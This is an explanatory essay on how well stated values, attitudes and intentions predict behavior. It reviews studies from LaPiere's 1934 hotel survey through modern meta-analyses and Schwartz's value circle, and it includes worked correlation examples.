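# Do values stated in language predict what people actually do?

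## What do value, attitude, behavior and prediction mean here?

People do not always vote, shop, eat or give money in line with the values they describe in surveys, conversation and online posts. Social psychologists have studied this mismatch since the 1930s, and economists have separately compared what people say they would pay with what they then pay. Computer scientists have taken up the question more recently, because language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) learn about human values mostly from writing. Findings from these fields can look contradictory when they are not, often because researchers mean different things by "value" or "predict".

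### Value, attitude, intention and behavior

Suppose Anna believes that caring for nature and other living things is among the most important aims in life. This belief is a value, and her disapproval of eating meat from factory farms is an attitude. Her plan on Sunday evening to eat no meat for a week is an intention. Her behavior is what she then eats: her mother's roast chicken on Tuesday, a burger on Friday, and no meat on the other five days.

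A value is a broad goal that a person considers worth pursuing across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) adds in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that values are tied to feelings, that they serve as standards for judging acts and people, and that people rank them by importance. The ranking matters most for prediction because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition and conformity but leave a person with less pleasure and independence. Anna faces the same kind of conflict at her Tuesday dinner, between her concern for animals and her wish to honor her mother.

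An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of a particular thing, group or act. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) takes this core definition from the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken and adds that an attitude need not be stable. Anna may have held her view of factory farming for years, or she may have formed it only when somebody asked.

An intention is a plan to perform a particular act that a person has stated. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe intentions as instructions that people give themselves, and they distinguish the wish for an outcome ("eat less meat") from the plan for an act ("no meat this week"). Behavior is what a person overtly does. Much of the research relies only on people's own reports of their behavior, which are weaker evidence than observation because people may misremember what they did, such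 as what they ate.

Researchers do not all define these terms the same way. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, count values as attitudes toward abstract ideas such as freedom or equality. Separating values from other attitudes is still useful, because a goal that applies everywhere and an opinion about one act give very different grounds for predicting what someone will do. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, distinguish a value as a lasting disposition from the same value at work in a given moment. In their account, a person who values benevolence is more sensitive to occasions that call for it but does not always act benevolently.

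### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz derived his list from three requirements that every human group faces: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of the group. The table below lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Central goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
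| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, from the self to society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
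| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Anna's concern for animals fits best under universalism, although the definition speaks of nature and does not name animals.

Neighboring values on the circle are compatible, meaning one act can serve both. Seeking success, for example, goes easily with seeking status. Values on opposite sides conflict, so pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others. If an attitude or behavior correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other nine should therefore fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* illustrates this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European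 Social Survey of 2002–3, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was lower among people who gave weight to conformity and tradition and higher among those who gave weight to universalism and hedonism.

Studies in 67 nations have found roughly this circle. The ten values are less distinct than the table suggests. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful, and a later version of the theory has 19. With the oldest questionnaire, analyses distinguished all ten values in only 30% of samples.

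### How the questionnaires work

That oldest questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first pick the values that matter most and least to them, then rate each term as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). It takes most people 10 to 20 minutes, and people with little schooling find it hard.

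Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to get around both problems. Respondents read brief descriptions of a person, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" for each one. The six possible answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The word "value" never appears. Schwartz has respondents compare the person to themselves, rather than themselves to the person, because people who start from themselves would think of many characteristics that the portrait leaves out. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits and takes two to five minutes. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the portraits for that value, according to documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute. Universalism has three portraits and conformity has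 two.

These raw scores need a correction. Suppose Anna and her brother both answer "like me" to the portraits of benevolence, but he gives that answer to nearly every portrait and she gives it to few others. Benevolence then ranks higher among her values than among his. Schwartz advises researchers to subtract each person's average answer, or to control for it statistically, because behavior should depend on the trade-off between values.

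Two or three portraits per value also make for a noisy measure. The usual index of how well the items for one value agree with each other, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1, and for the 21-item version it averages .57. Noise of this kind shrinks any correlation with behavior. If one takes alpha as the measure's reliability, the true correlation shrinks by a factor of √.57, or about .75, so that a true .40 would show up as .30 even if the researcher had measured the behavior perfectly. (Alpha probably understates the reliability of so broad a concept, which makes this a pessimistic figure.)

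Schwartz raises a more obvious worry, that people may be paying lip service to values. He points to data from Finland and Israel in which people inclined to present themselves in a flattering light did not rate values as more important than other people did. That answers this worry, but it doesn't show whether people who rate nature highly also treat it better. Finding out requires observing their behavior and measuring how closely it matches their ratings.

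### Correlation and variance explained

Researchers usually measure prediction with the correlation, r. A researcher gives each person in a group two scores, say one for universalism and one for meatless meals per month, and calculates how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) each score is above or below the group's average. The researcher then multiplies each person's two results and averages the products over the group to get r. It is 1 when the two scores fit a rising straight line exactly, −1 when they fit a falling one exactly, and 0 when a straight line through the data doesn't help predict one score from the other.

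The square of r is the share of variance explained. Suppose someone guesses how many meatless meals each person in the group eats. With no other information, the best guess for everyone is the group's average. Knowing each person's universalism score improves the guesses, and r² is the fraction by which the average squared error falls.

The table below shows what three levels of r mean in a simple case where half of the people score high on a value and half of all the people perform the act.

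| r | Variance explained | Of 100 high scorers, number who act | Of 100 low scorers, number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 4% | 60 | 40 |
| .4 | 16% | 70 | 30 |
| .6 | 36% | 80 | 20 |

The effect in the first row looks negligible in the second column, but a campaign manager or an insurer would pay for a difference between 60 and 40. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* lists squaring r among the habits that mislead. It treats even an r of .05 as potentially consequential in the fairly short run, though very small for explaining a single event. An r of .4 describes how differences between people in one score go with differences between them in the other, not how any one person behaves. It does not mean, for example, that Anna lives up to her values 40% of the time.

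### The level gap is a separate question

When people complain that others do not practice what they preach, they usually mean that others fail to do what they said they would, and r does not measure how often that happens. Suppose a charity asks 100 people whether they would donate, and 90 say yes. Later, 30 of those 90 donate, and none of the other 10 do.

| Case one | Donated | Did not donate | Total |
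|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Said no | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The level gap is the difference between the share who say they would act and the share who do, here 90% minus 30%, or 60 percentage points. For a table of this kind r is the product of the two "consistent" cells minus the product of the two "inconsistent" ones, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

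r = (30 × 10 − 60 × 0) / √(90 × 10 × 30 × 70) ≈ .22

The gap is very large, and the correlation is modest but positive. An r of .22 is the highest possible with these totals, because every donor had said yes. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

In the second case 50 people say yes and 50 donate, but only 25 people do both.

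| Case two | Donated | Did not donate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Said no | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Now the level gap is zero, and so is r, since 25 × 25 − 25 × 25 = 0. Those who said no gave as often as those who said yes. A treasurer who set the charity's budget by counting promises would do well in case two but badly in case one. The answers in case two would not help a fundraiser decide whom to telephone, while those in case one would at least let her cross off ten names. Conversely, if people promise different sums and each gives exactly half of what they promised, r is 1 even though half the money is missing.

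Both questions are legitimate, but evidence on one does not answer the other. The most famous study in the field, Richard LaPiere's 1934 report, concerns a gap in levels, since it describes hotels and restaurants that served Chinese guests and later said they would not. The term "literal inconsistency" also concerns a gap in levels. The National Cancer Institute in the United States takes it from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein and uses it for people's tendency not to do what they say. *Explaining the discrepancy between intentions and actions* (Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal, 2004) found such a gap in voting in a referendum on a payment, where people overstated their willingness to pay when the vote was hypothetical. Sheeran and Webb use the same two-by-two layout for intentions and call the people in the upper right cell, who intend to act but do not, "inclined abstainers".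 There are 60 of them in case one.

### Predicting, causing and justifying

Suppose Anna's Sunday plan is associated with fewer meat dishes during the week, and the same is true for most people. Then intentions predict behavior, meaning that knowing someone's plan helps us guess what they will eat. But the plan may not be the cause. Anna may share a kitchen with a vegetarian, which makes her more likely both to make the plan and to eat meals without meat.

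To test whether intentions cause behavior, researchers have to change people's intentions and measure what they do afterward. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of .53 between intentions and later behavior across 422 studies. In experiments that raised people's intentions by a medium to large amount, behavior changed by only about a third of a standard deviation (.36). On this evidence, intentions do cause some behavior, but less than one would expect from the correlation alone.

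Behavior can also influence attitudes. After eating the burger on Friday night, Anna may decide that farm animals probably do not suffer very much. A textbook guide from the publisher Zanichelli (2016) describes two ways this can happen. In self-perception, people infer their attitudes from what they do. In cognitive dissonance, a freely chosen act that violates an important attitude causes discomfort, which people relieve by changing the attitude to fit the act. Schwartz also lists justifying actions among the uses of values. If Anna fills out the questionnaire on Saturday, her answers will match her meals rather well, but the match will not show whether her values could have predicted them. When reading a study, it therefore matters whether people stated their values before or after they acted, because statements made afterward may reflect the act rather than predict it.

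Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says she prefers, as when Anna tells an interviewer that she would pay more for eggs from free-range hens. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices, such as the eggs she buys. Economists have built a formal theory on such inferences.

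## How well do stated attitudes and intentions predict behavior?

### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

Psychologists usually trace their doubts about stated attitudes to Richard LaPiere, a sociologist who toured the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away often. Only one of the 251 establishments they visited refused them. Six months later, he wrote to all 251 to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. He received 128 replies, 118 of which (92%) were no.

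The study has obvious flaws. An owner or manager probably answered the letter, while a desk clerk or waiter had dealt with the couple. LaPiere's presence may have helped the couple get service, although they were also served on 31 occasions without him. They were charming and well dressed and spoke English without an accent, so they may have been nothing like the guests a hotelkeeper pictured when reading the letter. Nearly half of the establishments never replied.

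LaPiere found that far more hotelkeepers said they would refuse Chinese guests than actually did, but with only one refusal in 251 visits, his data cannot show whether the more prejudiced hotelkeepers treated Chinese guests worse than the less prejudiced ones.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers also got LaPiere's conclusion wrong. LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. On that definition, he had seen the hotelkeepers' attitudes at the front desk, and the questionnaire had failed to measure them. He advised using questionnaires only for matters that stay symbolic, such as predicting votes from political opinions. This reading is fairer to LaPiere. But if an attitude is by definition a tendency to act, attitudes and actions can hardly disagree, and we still need to find out how well questionnaire answers predict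 actions.

Nobody can rerun the study to find out, as Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, points out. (Federal law has since made such refusals illegal.)

### Campbell's thresholds

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell defended the hotelkeepers differently, arguing that they had not been inconsistent. Two acts can express the same attitude but differ greatly in difficulty. Writing "no" to a stranger is very easy, while turning away two polite people in person risks a scene and loses a night's takings. A moderately prejudiced hotelkeeper will therefore refuse guests in writing but accept them when they arrive.

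*The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) compares this to a mathematics test. A student who can add but cannot integrate is not contradicting herself, because integration is harder. By the same logic, a hotelkeeper may consistently refuse Chinese guests both in writing and in person, only in writing, or never. The only pattern that would count against Campbell's account is a hotelkeeper who turns the couple away at the desk and then writes back that Chinese guests are welcome, and LaPiere's data can contain at most one such case.

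Campbell assumed that anyone who performs a hard act will also perform every easier one. Real people are less orderly, so Kaiser and Wilson use a model that gives only the probability p of an act:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = strength of the attitude − cost of the act

Suppose a hotelkeeper's prejudice has the same strength, 1, by letter and in person, but refusing has a difficulty of −1 by letter and 5 in person. Strength minus difficulty is 2 for the letter, which gives an 88% probability of refusing, and −4 in person, which gives about 2%. The numbers are invented, but the resulting probabilities are close to what LaPiere saw.

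Campbell worried that this was circular. If a researcher infers the prejudice from the refusals, the prejudice will naturally "explain" them. To address this, Kaiser and Wilson estimate the attitude from one set of responses and use it to predict others. They tried this on data from the 1984 US presidential election. They estimated voters' attitudes from their judgments of and feelings about the candidates, then accounted for whom people planned to vote for and whom they later reported voting for. The method also requires acts to have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, which researchers have to check. For example, the order would be different for a hotelkeeper who fears leaving a written record of a refusal more than causing a scene in the lobby.

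By Campbell's argument, the hotelkeepers were not inconsistent, but if the couple had written ahead and believed the replies, they would have stayed at home. To predict how often people will do something from their stated attitudes, we also need to know how hard it is to do.

### Wicker's review

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies and found that correlations between attitudes and behavior were rarely above .30 and often close to zero. *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation* (Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues, 2018) revisits some of his evidence, including Victor Vroom's summary of 15 studies, which compared how employees felt about their work with how their employers rated their performance. The overall correlation was .14, and it would have been lower without one doubtful study.

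In a second study, of factory workers and their union, Dean (1958) found that about 80% of the workers attended no union meetings, yet 91% of these absentees had a favorable opinion of the union. With so many absentees in favor, the correlation between opinion and attendance could not have exceeded about .14, even if every attendee had liked the union. Attendance was more closely related to whether workers thought that working conditions had improved since the union arrived. Only 37% of absentees thought so, compared with 69% of attendees, a correlation of about .26. Kruglanski and colleagues take this as a sign that people act on what they expect an act to achieve as well as on what they like.

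In the third study, from 1965, during the civil rights movement, Linn asked white women whether they would hypothetically agree to pose for a widely distributed photograph with a Black man. Linn later asked them to consent to such a photograph for what they believed was a real racial integration program. For 59% of the women, the later decision did not match the earlier answer. The mismatch was largest among those whose first answers had been most positive, though they also had the most room to become less willing. Hypothetical questions like these also raise the problem of hypothetical bias, which economists have studied in more detail.

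Wicker's conclusion was damaging because so much research assumed the opposite. In 1935, Gordon Allport had called attitude the most indispensable concept in American social psychology, and researchers commonly treated an attitude as a disposition to act. If they were wrong, decades of questionnaires had measured little more than how people answer questionnaires, and campaigns that changed people's minds might not change their behavior.

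A later review of the same literature, *Attitudes and behavior*, reached a milder conclusion than Wicker's. Most studies had found a positive relation, large enough to suggest that attitudes capture something relevant to behavior but too small for measuring attitudes to replace measuring behavior. Part of the disagreement was over how to interpret a correlation of .30. Wicker emphasized that it explains less than 10% of the variance, but it can also mean that 65 of 100 people with a favorable attitude act, compared with 35 of 100 with an unfavorable one.

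### Asking about the right act

In the most influential reply, *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued that every behavior has four elements: an action, the target it is directed at, a context and a time. Attitudes have the same elements, although a questionnaire often leaves some of them unspecified. Their principle of correspondence holds that an attitude will predict a behavior well only if the two match on these elements. In the studies they reviewed, strong relations appeared only where at least the target and the action matched.

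LaPiere's letter meets this standard poorly. It concerned an entire people, while the behavior involved two particular guests, in a different context and at a different time.

In a study published in 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women four increasingly specific questions about birth control and checked two years later whether the women had used the pill.

| Attitude toward | Correlation with using the pill | Variance explained |
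|---|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 | 1% |
| Birth control pills | .32 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | .53 | 28% |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 | 32% |

Every row covers the same women and the same behavior, so the difference must come from the question. Most of the improvement in prediction comes from naming the target (the pill) and then the action (using it). Adding the time period improves it only a little more, which agrees with what Ajzen and Fishbein found in the literature. A researcher who had asked only the first question would have reported almost no relationship between attitudes and contraceptive use.

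The principle also makes sense of an old result that bad measurement cannot explain. In 1937 Stephen Corey compared students' attitudes toward cheating with how much they cheated when grading their own tests, and found a correlation of .02. Armitage and Christian point out that Corey had deliberately used an established, reliable attitude scale. But the scale measured attitudes toward cheating in general, and the behavior was changing particular answers on particular tests.

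One objection is that correspondence makes prediction too easy. The closer a question is to the act, the less surprising it is that the answer predicts it, and a question about using the pill in the next two years is close to asking women for their plans. Correspondence also gives little help to someone who knows only a person's general views, as is usually the case for anyone who has read what another person believes but has never asked about a specific act. To restore correspondence for general views, researchers can measure a broader range of behavior.

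### Adding up many acts

Anna's concern for animals is a poor predictor of what she eats on Tuesday, because her dinner also depends on what her mother cooked. Over a few months of dinners, such other influences partly cancel out. A short calculation can show why adding up acts (aggregation) improves prediction.

Suppose an attitude correlates r with each of k acts, and the acts correlate c with one another on average. Put every act on a scale with a variance of 1 and add them up. The covariance of the attitude with the sum is kr, since each act contributes r. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)c, because each act contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different acts contributes c. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the correlation between the attitude and the total:

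r_k = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If an attitude correlates only .15 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate .10 with each other, the attitude correlates about .39 with their total (.15 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × .10) = .67 / 1.70).

| Number of acts | Correlation with the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | .15 |
| 5 | .28 |
| 20 | .39 |
| 100 | .45 |
| No limit | .47 |

The variance explained rises from about 2% for one act to about 16% for twenty, even though attitudes are no stronger. This increase depends on the acts being only weakly correlated with each other. If they correlated .50 instead of .10, using twenty acts would raise the correlation between attitude and behavior only to .21, because each new act would add little new information.

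Real data show much the same pattern. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman (1976) measured the environmental attitudes of residents of an American town, then gave them 14 chances to act on those attitudes over the following months, including signing petitions, picking up litter and putting out recycling weekly. Attitudes correlated .29 on average with the single acts and .62 with the total. The formula gives the same result if the acts correlated about .16 with each other.

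The higher figure, however, is for how much residents do for the environment overall. Weigel and Newman could predict with some confidence which residents would be more active, but they could predict no better than before whether a given resident would put out her recycling next Thursday. Critics who point to single lapses and defenders who point to totals may therefore both be right about the same people.

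Averaging over people can also raise correlations. Brauer (2023), in *Stuck on Intergroup Attitudes*, reports that implicit attitudes (automatic associations that are hard to control) predict discrimination strongly across counties or states but only weakly across individuals. A county's average is therefore useful for deciding where to send housing inspectors, but it is not evidence of how any one landlord behaves.

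### Correcting for unreliable measures

A researcher who knows how reliable both measures are, on a scale from 0 to 1, can estimate what the correlation would have been without the random error that shrinks it:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the attitude measure × reliability of the behavior measure)

Suppose a study finds a correlation of .30 between an attitude scale with a reliability of .80 and a behavior measure with a reliability of .50. The product of the reliabilities is .40, its square root is .63, and the corrected correlation is .30 / .63, or about .47. Variance explained rises from 9% to 22%. Most of this correction comes from the behavior measure's low reliability. Psychologists have put a lot of work into making questionnaires reliable, but they often observe behavior only once, and one occasion is a very noisy sample of how a person usually acts.

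This correction and aggregation largely address the same error. Aggregation removes it by observing more acts, while the correction estimates what the correlation would be without it. In the example with twenty acts, any two acts correlate at .10, so the reliability of a single act as a measure of the general tendency is .10. Correcting the single-act correlation for this gives .15 / √.10 = .47, which is the limit in the last row of the table. Correcting an aggregated correlation for the unreliability of a single act would therefore adjust for the same error twice.

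Corrected figures are also easy to misuse. If the behavior measure in the study above had a reliability of .20, the same .30 would become .75, and a small error in estimating that reliability would change the result a great deal. A corrected correlation is useful for judging a theory about attitudes, but anyone making predictions from the actual questionnaire has to use the uncorrected one. Some correlations also stay weak after correction. Corey's .02 would rise only to .04 if both of his measures had a reliability as low as .50.

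### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found a mean correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behavior. That is higher than Wicker's ceiling of .30, though perhaps by less than researchers' change of mood would suggest.

Kraus also found that the correlation was higher when attitude and behavior were equally specific, as Ajzen and Fishbein had predicted. It was also higher when people were certain of their attitudes, when those attitudes were stable, and when people had direct experience with what the attitudes were about. Two of his findings about method are reasons to treat the average correlation with caution. Correlations were higher when people reported their own behavior than when somebody else recorded it, possibly because attitude and behavior were then both measured by self-report. They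 were also higher outside student samples, so experiments on undergraduates may understate how well attitudes predict behavior in the wider population.

Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, analyzed 1,001 correlations from 797 studies. They suspected that psychologists had focused too much on attitudes and too little on the behaviors. For a behavior of average difficulty, under average social pressure to perform it, the mean correlation between attitude and behavior was .41. When both pressure and difficulty were one standard deviation above average, it fell to .30, and variance explained fell from 17% to 9%. The pattern held for attitudes toward specific acts and for attitudes toward issues and social groups.

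Attitudes predict behavior best when people are fairly free to act on them. People may do something they dislike under social pressure, or fail to do something they like because it is hard. Posing for Linn's photograph was hard and risked social standing, and refusing guests face to face was also hard. Some of the field's most discouraging cases therefore come from situations where Campbell or Wallace and colleagues would expect attitudes to predict behavior poorly.

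The moderators in Kraus's list are hard to interpret. Suppose people who can quickly state their attitude toward a brand of coffee are also more likely to buy it. The ready attitude may guide the purchase, or years of buying the coffee may have produced both the ready attitude and the next purchase. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, avoided this problem by including only studies of things participants had never encountered before, such as unfamiliar puzzles, new products or a proposed university policy. Participants learned about the object, stated their attitude, and only then had a chance to act. The studies also had to observe overt behavior, not just intentions. These criteria left 41 studies with 128 conditions and 4,598 participants.

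Attitudes predicted behavior best when they came to mind easily and were stable over time. Direct experience and repeatedly stating an attitude both made it come to mind more easily. Attitudes were more stable when people were confident in them, when they had formed them from information relevant to the behavior, and when that information all supported the same side.

An experiment in the analysis, by Berger and Mitchell (1989), illustrates the first part. Attitude and behavior correlated .78 among participants who had direct experience with the object, .69 among those who had received favorable information about it repeatedly, and .48 among those who had received it only once. The last group also took longer to state their attitudes, 3.1 seconds compared with about 2.6 for the other two. The groups were small, and with 25 people a correlation of .48 is compatible with a true value anywhere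 from about .10 to .74, which is why Glasman and Albarracín needed so many conditions to see a pattern.

This clean design is unlike ordinary life. In many of the conditions, participants could act almost immediately after the question, and in ordinary life most people have heard more than one side of anything they feel strongly about. Even so, the design gives better reason than the earlier reviews to think that attitudes can come before behavior, because participants had no past behavior toward the object for their attitudes to reflect.

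### Intentions, and what happens when people change their minds

Intentions predict behavior better than attitudes do. Sheeran and Webb's average correlation of .53 corresponds to 28% of the variance in behavior, and Brauer cites an older estimate of about a quarter. Correspondence again partly explains the advantage, since a question about an intention normally names the same act that the researcher later checks. People also take obstacles into account when they form a plan. Anna may love the idea of giving up meat and still not intend to do it the week she stays with her mother.

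Psychologists were slow to test whether changing what people think or plan also changes what they do. Leon Festinger, who had developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, complained about this in a 1963 address, *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*. After three decades of research on persuasion, he could find only three studies of whether people whose opinions had changed then behaved differently, and the limited data were somewhat contrary to expectations.

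*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group, succeeded in strengthening the treated group's intentions, and then compared the two groups' behavior. On average, the treatments raised intentions by .66 of a standard deviation, which produced the .36 change in behavior that Sheeran and Webb report. If half of an untreated group would have acted, a change in behavior of that size would raise the share to about 64%.

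The experiments changed behavior by .36 of a standard deviation, which is about what we would expect from the correlation of .53. If the correlation arose entirely because intentions cause behavior, raising intentions by a full standard deviation should raise behavior by .53 of one. The treatments raised intentions by only .66 of a standard deviation, so behavior should rise by .66 × .53, or .35. The close match may be luck, since the correlation and the experimental effects are averages from different sets of studies. Intentions may also account for less than the full .36, because a program that persuades people to exercise may also show them how, or find them a gym, and so change their behavior in ways that don't depend on their intentions.

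*A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy* (Albarracin, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, *Nature Reviews Psychology*), the broadest recent synthesis, compares influences on behavior other than intentions as targets for change. It draws on 145 research papers about health, the environment, money, work and other areas. It gives more weight to interventions than to correlations, because a correlation between, say, social norms and behavior may really be due to attitudes that go along with the norms. Among interventions aimed at individuals, supplying knowledge did least, followed by targeting general attitudes, such as attitudes toward vegetables. Targeting attitudes toward a specific behavior, such as eating vegetables, was more effective, and only training in the skills for that behavior and targeting habits ranked higher. The distinction between general and specific attitudes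 therefore matters for changing behavior as well as predicting it.

Among social and structural interventions, making a behavior easier, such as by giving people access to what they need for it, ranked first. Incentives ranked second, and legal and administrative sanctions ranked last. These rankings are based on simple averages across very different studies, and the categories overlap. For example, telling people that their neighbors use less energy is classified as an intervention on norms, but it may also make them like saving energy more. The top and bottom of the ranking are probably more reliable than the middle.

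Behavior can also change without a change in attitudes. Brauer describes a field experiment by Salma Mousa, published in 2020, with Iraqi Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Mousa randomly assigned them to all-Christian soccer teams or to teams with Muslim teammates for a two-month league. Players from the mixed teams were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later, but their attitudes toward Muslims had not changed. In Nigeria, Scacco and Warren found that Christians and Muslims who took a computer course together discriminated less 16 weeks later than those in separate classes, again with no effect on attitudes.

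Brauer concludes that changing attitudes is neither necessary nor sufficient for changing behavior toward other groups, and that researchers should focus more on norms and practical obstacles. The two experiments support the first conclusion well. They do not contradict Kraus's correlation of .38, because an intervention can change everyone's behavior by the same amount and leave the gap between more and less prejudiced players unchanged. A questionnaire given before the season could still have helped predict who would sign up again, even though the soccer, rather than any change in attitudes that Mousa could measure, raised the number who did.

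## How well do broad personal values predict behavior?

Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of correspondence implies that Anna's universalism score should be a poor guide to what she eats on a particular Tuesday, but a better guide to how she lives over a year. Psychologists keep using such scores partly because the same ten might help predict diet, votes and donations, each of which would otherwise need its own questions.

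Published links between values and behavior range from almost nonexistent to fairly strong. Much of this variation depends on which behaviors researchers choose to study and who reports them.

### Acts picked to match a value

In *Values and Behavior*, the best-known test, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) adapted a method from research on personality traits. For each of the ten values, they chose common, recurring behaviors that they expected to express mainly that value. They then measured how important each value was to people and how often people performed the behaviors. According to Skimina and colleagues, each set of behaviors correlated most strongly with the value it was meant to express, and also positively with that value's neighbors on the circle.

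Bardi and Schwartz found strong relations between values and behavior for stimulation and tradition, and moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction. The relations were only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. The weak result for benevolence may seem odd, since people have chances to be kind to their friends and relatives every day.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values predict behavior less well than others. Suppose 50 people rate benevolence highly and 50 do not, and all have a parent in the hospital. Relatives expect a visit, so 48 of the first group go and so do 45 of the second. The correlation between value and visit is only about .12. But nobody expects people to take up rock climbing. If 35 of 50 people who value stimulation try it, and 15 of 50 people who don't value stimulation also try it, the correlation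 is .40. Benevolence may motivate many of the hospital visitors, but social pressure leads most of the others to visit too. Wallace and colleagues found that social pressure also weakens the link between attitudes and behavior.

If this is right, people can sincerely care about benevolence even though it correlates weakly with behavior. The weak correlation means that we can't tell who cares most from who turns up at the hospital.

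The strong results also come from a best case for prediction. Bardi and Schwartz chose behaviors that ought to express a value, which is a sensible way to check whether a values questionnaire measures what it should, but most of what people do in a day does not obviously express any one value. In later studies of this type, some of the behavior questions even included the motive. Skimina and colleagues list "Do risky things for the thrill of it" as an example for stimulation and "Learn something just for the joy of learning" for self-direction. Someone who reports often doing risky things for the thrill of it is describing a behavior, but is also telling the researcher again that they like thrills.

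### When the same person reports both

Even with neutral wording, having the same person rate their values and report their behavior can make the two seem correlated when they aren't. If Anna likes to think of herself as someone who cares about nature, that self-image can both raise her rating of universalism and make her remember the vegetable curry better than the burger. Psychologists call this problem shared method variance.

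A simple model gives an idea of how much it matters. Suppose that a share s of the differences between people in both scores comes from self-image, and that the rest comes from their actual values and behavior. If self-image is otherwise unrelated to either, then

observed r = (1 − s) × true r + s

If self-image accounts for a fifth of the variance in each score, a true correlation of .20 appears as .36, and a true correlation of zero appears as .20. Schwartz advises subtracting each person's average answer, which removes a habit of agreeing with everything but not Anna's wish to be good to animals.

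One remedy is to have someone else report the behavior. Schwartz and several colleagues used partners' ratings of behavior in a 2017 study of 1,857 people in four countries. As Skimina and colleagues summarize the result, a behavior often results from a trade-off between values on one side of the circle that promote it and values on the opposite side that inhibit it. A person's willingness to take risks, for instance, would depend on how much they value security as well as on how much they value stimulation.

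Anna's partner has less reason to flatter her than she does, but his report isn't fully independent of hers. He has heard her talk about factory farming for years and may rate her partly on what she says, and he doesn't see what she eats for lunch.

### Acts that nobody picked for their values

Skimina and colleagues avoided choosing the behaviors themselves by using an existing list of 209 everyday acts, from washing dishes to going to a casino, which its author had compiled to cover the range of ordinary life. In their first study, 703 Polish adults reported how often they had done each one in the past year. About two weeks later, the same people filled out a questionnaire that measures the 19 values in Schwartz's newer theory. The delay was meant to make it harder for people to make their two sets of answers consistent.

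Most of the correlations were quite weak. The table shows the strongest positive one for six of the values, after the researchers accounted for age and gender.

| Value | Everyday act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Listening to a religious program | .37 |
| Self-direction in thought | Buying a book | .32 |
| Hedonism | Getting drunk | .26 |
| Universalism (nature) | Changing a habit to help the environment | .25 |
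| Achievement | Looking at clothes on eBay | .16 |
| Benevolence (caring) | Writing poetry | .12 |

The first four rows make sense, but the last two seem to result from which acts were on the list. It included almost nothing about work or study, where people pursue achievement, and little about how people treat their friends and family. Benevolence again predicted behavior poorly, but this time the lack of relevant acts is enough to explain it. Skimina and colleagues found clear traces in behavior for only four of the 19 values, weak traces for six and none for nine.

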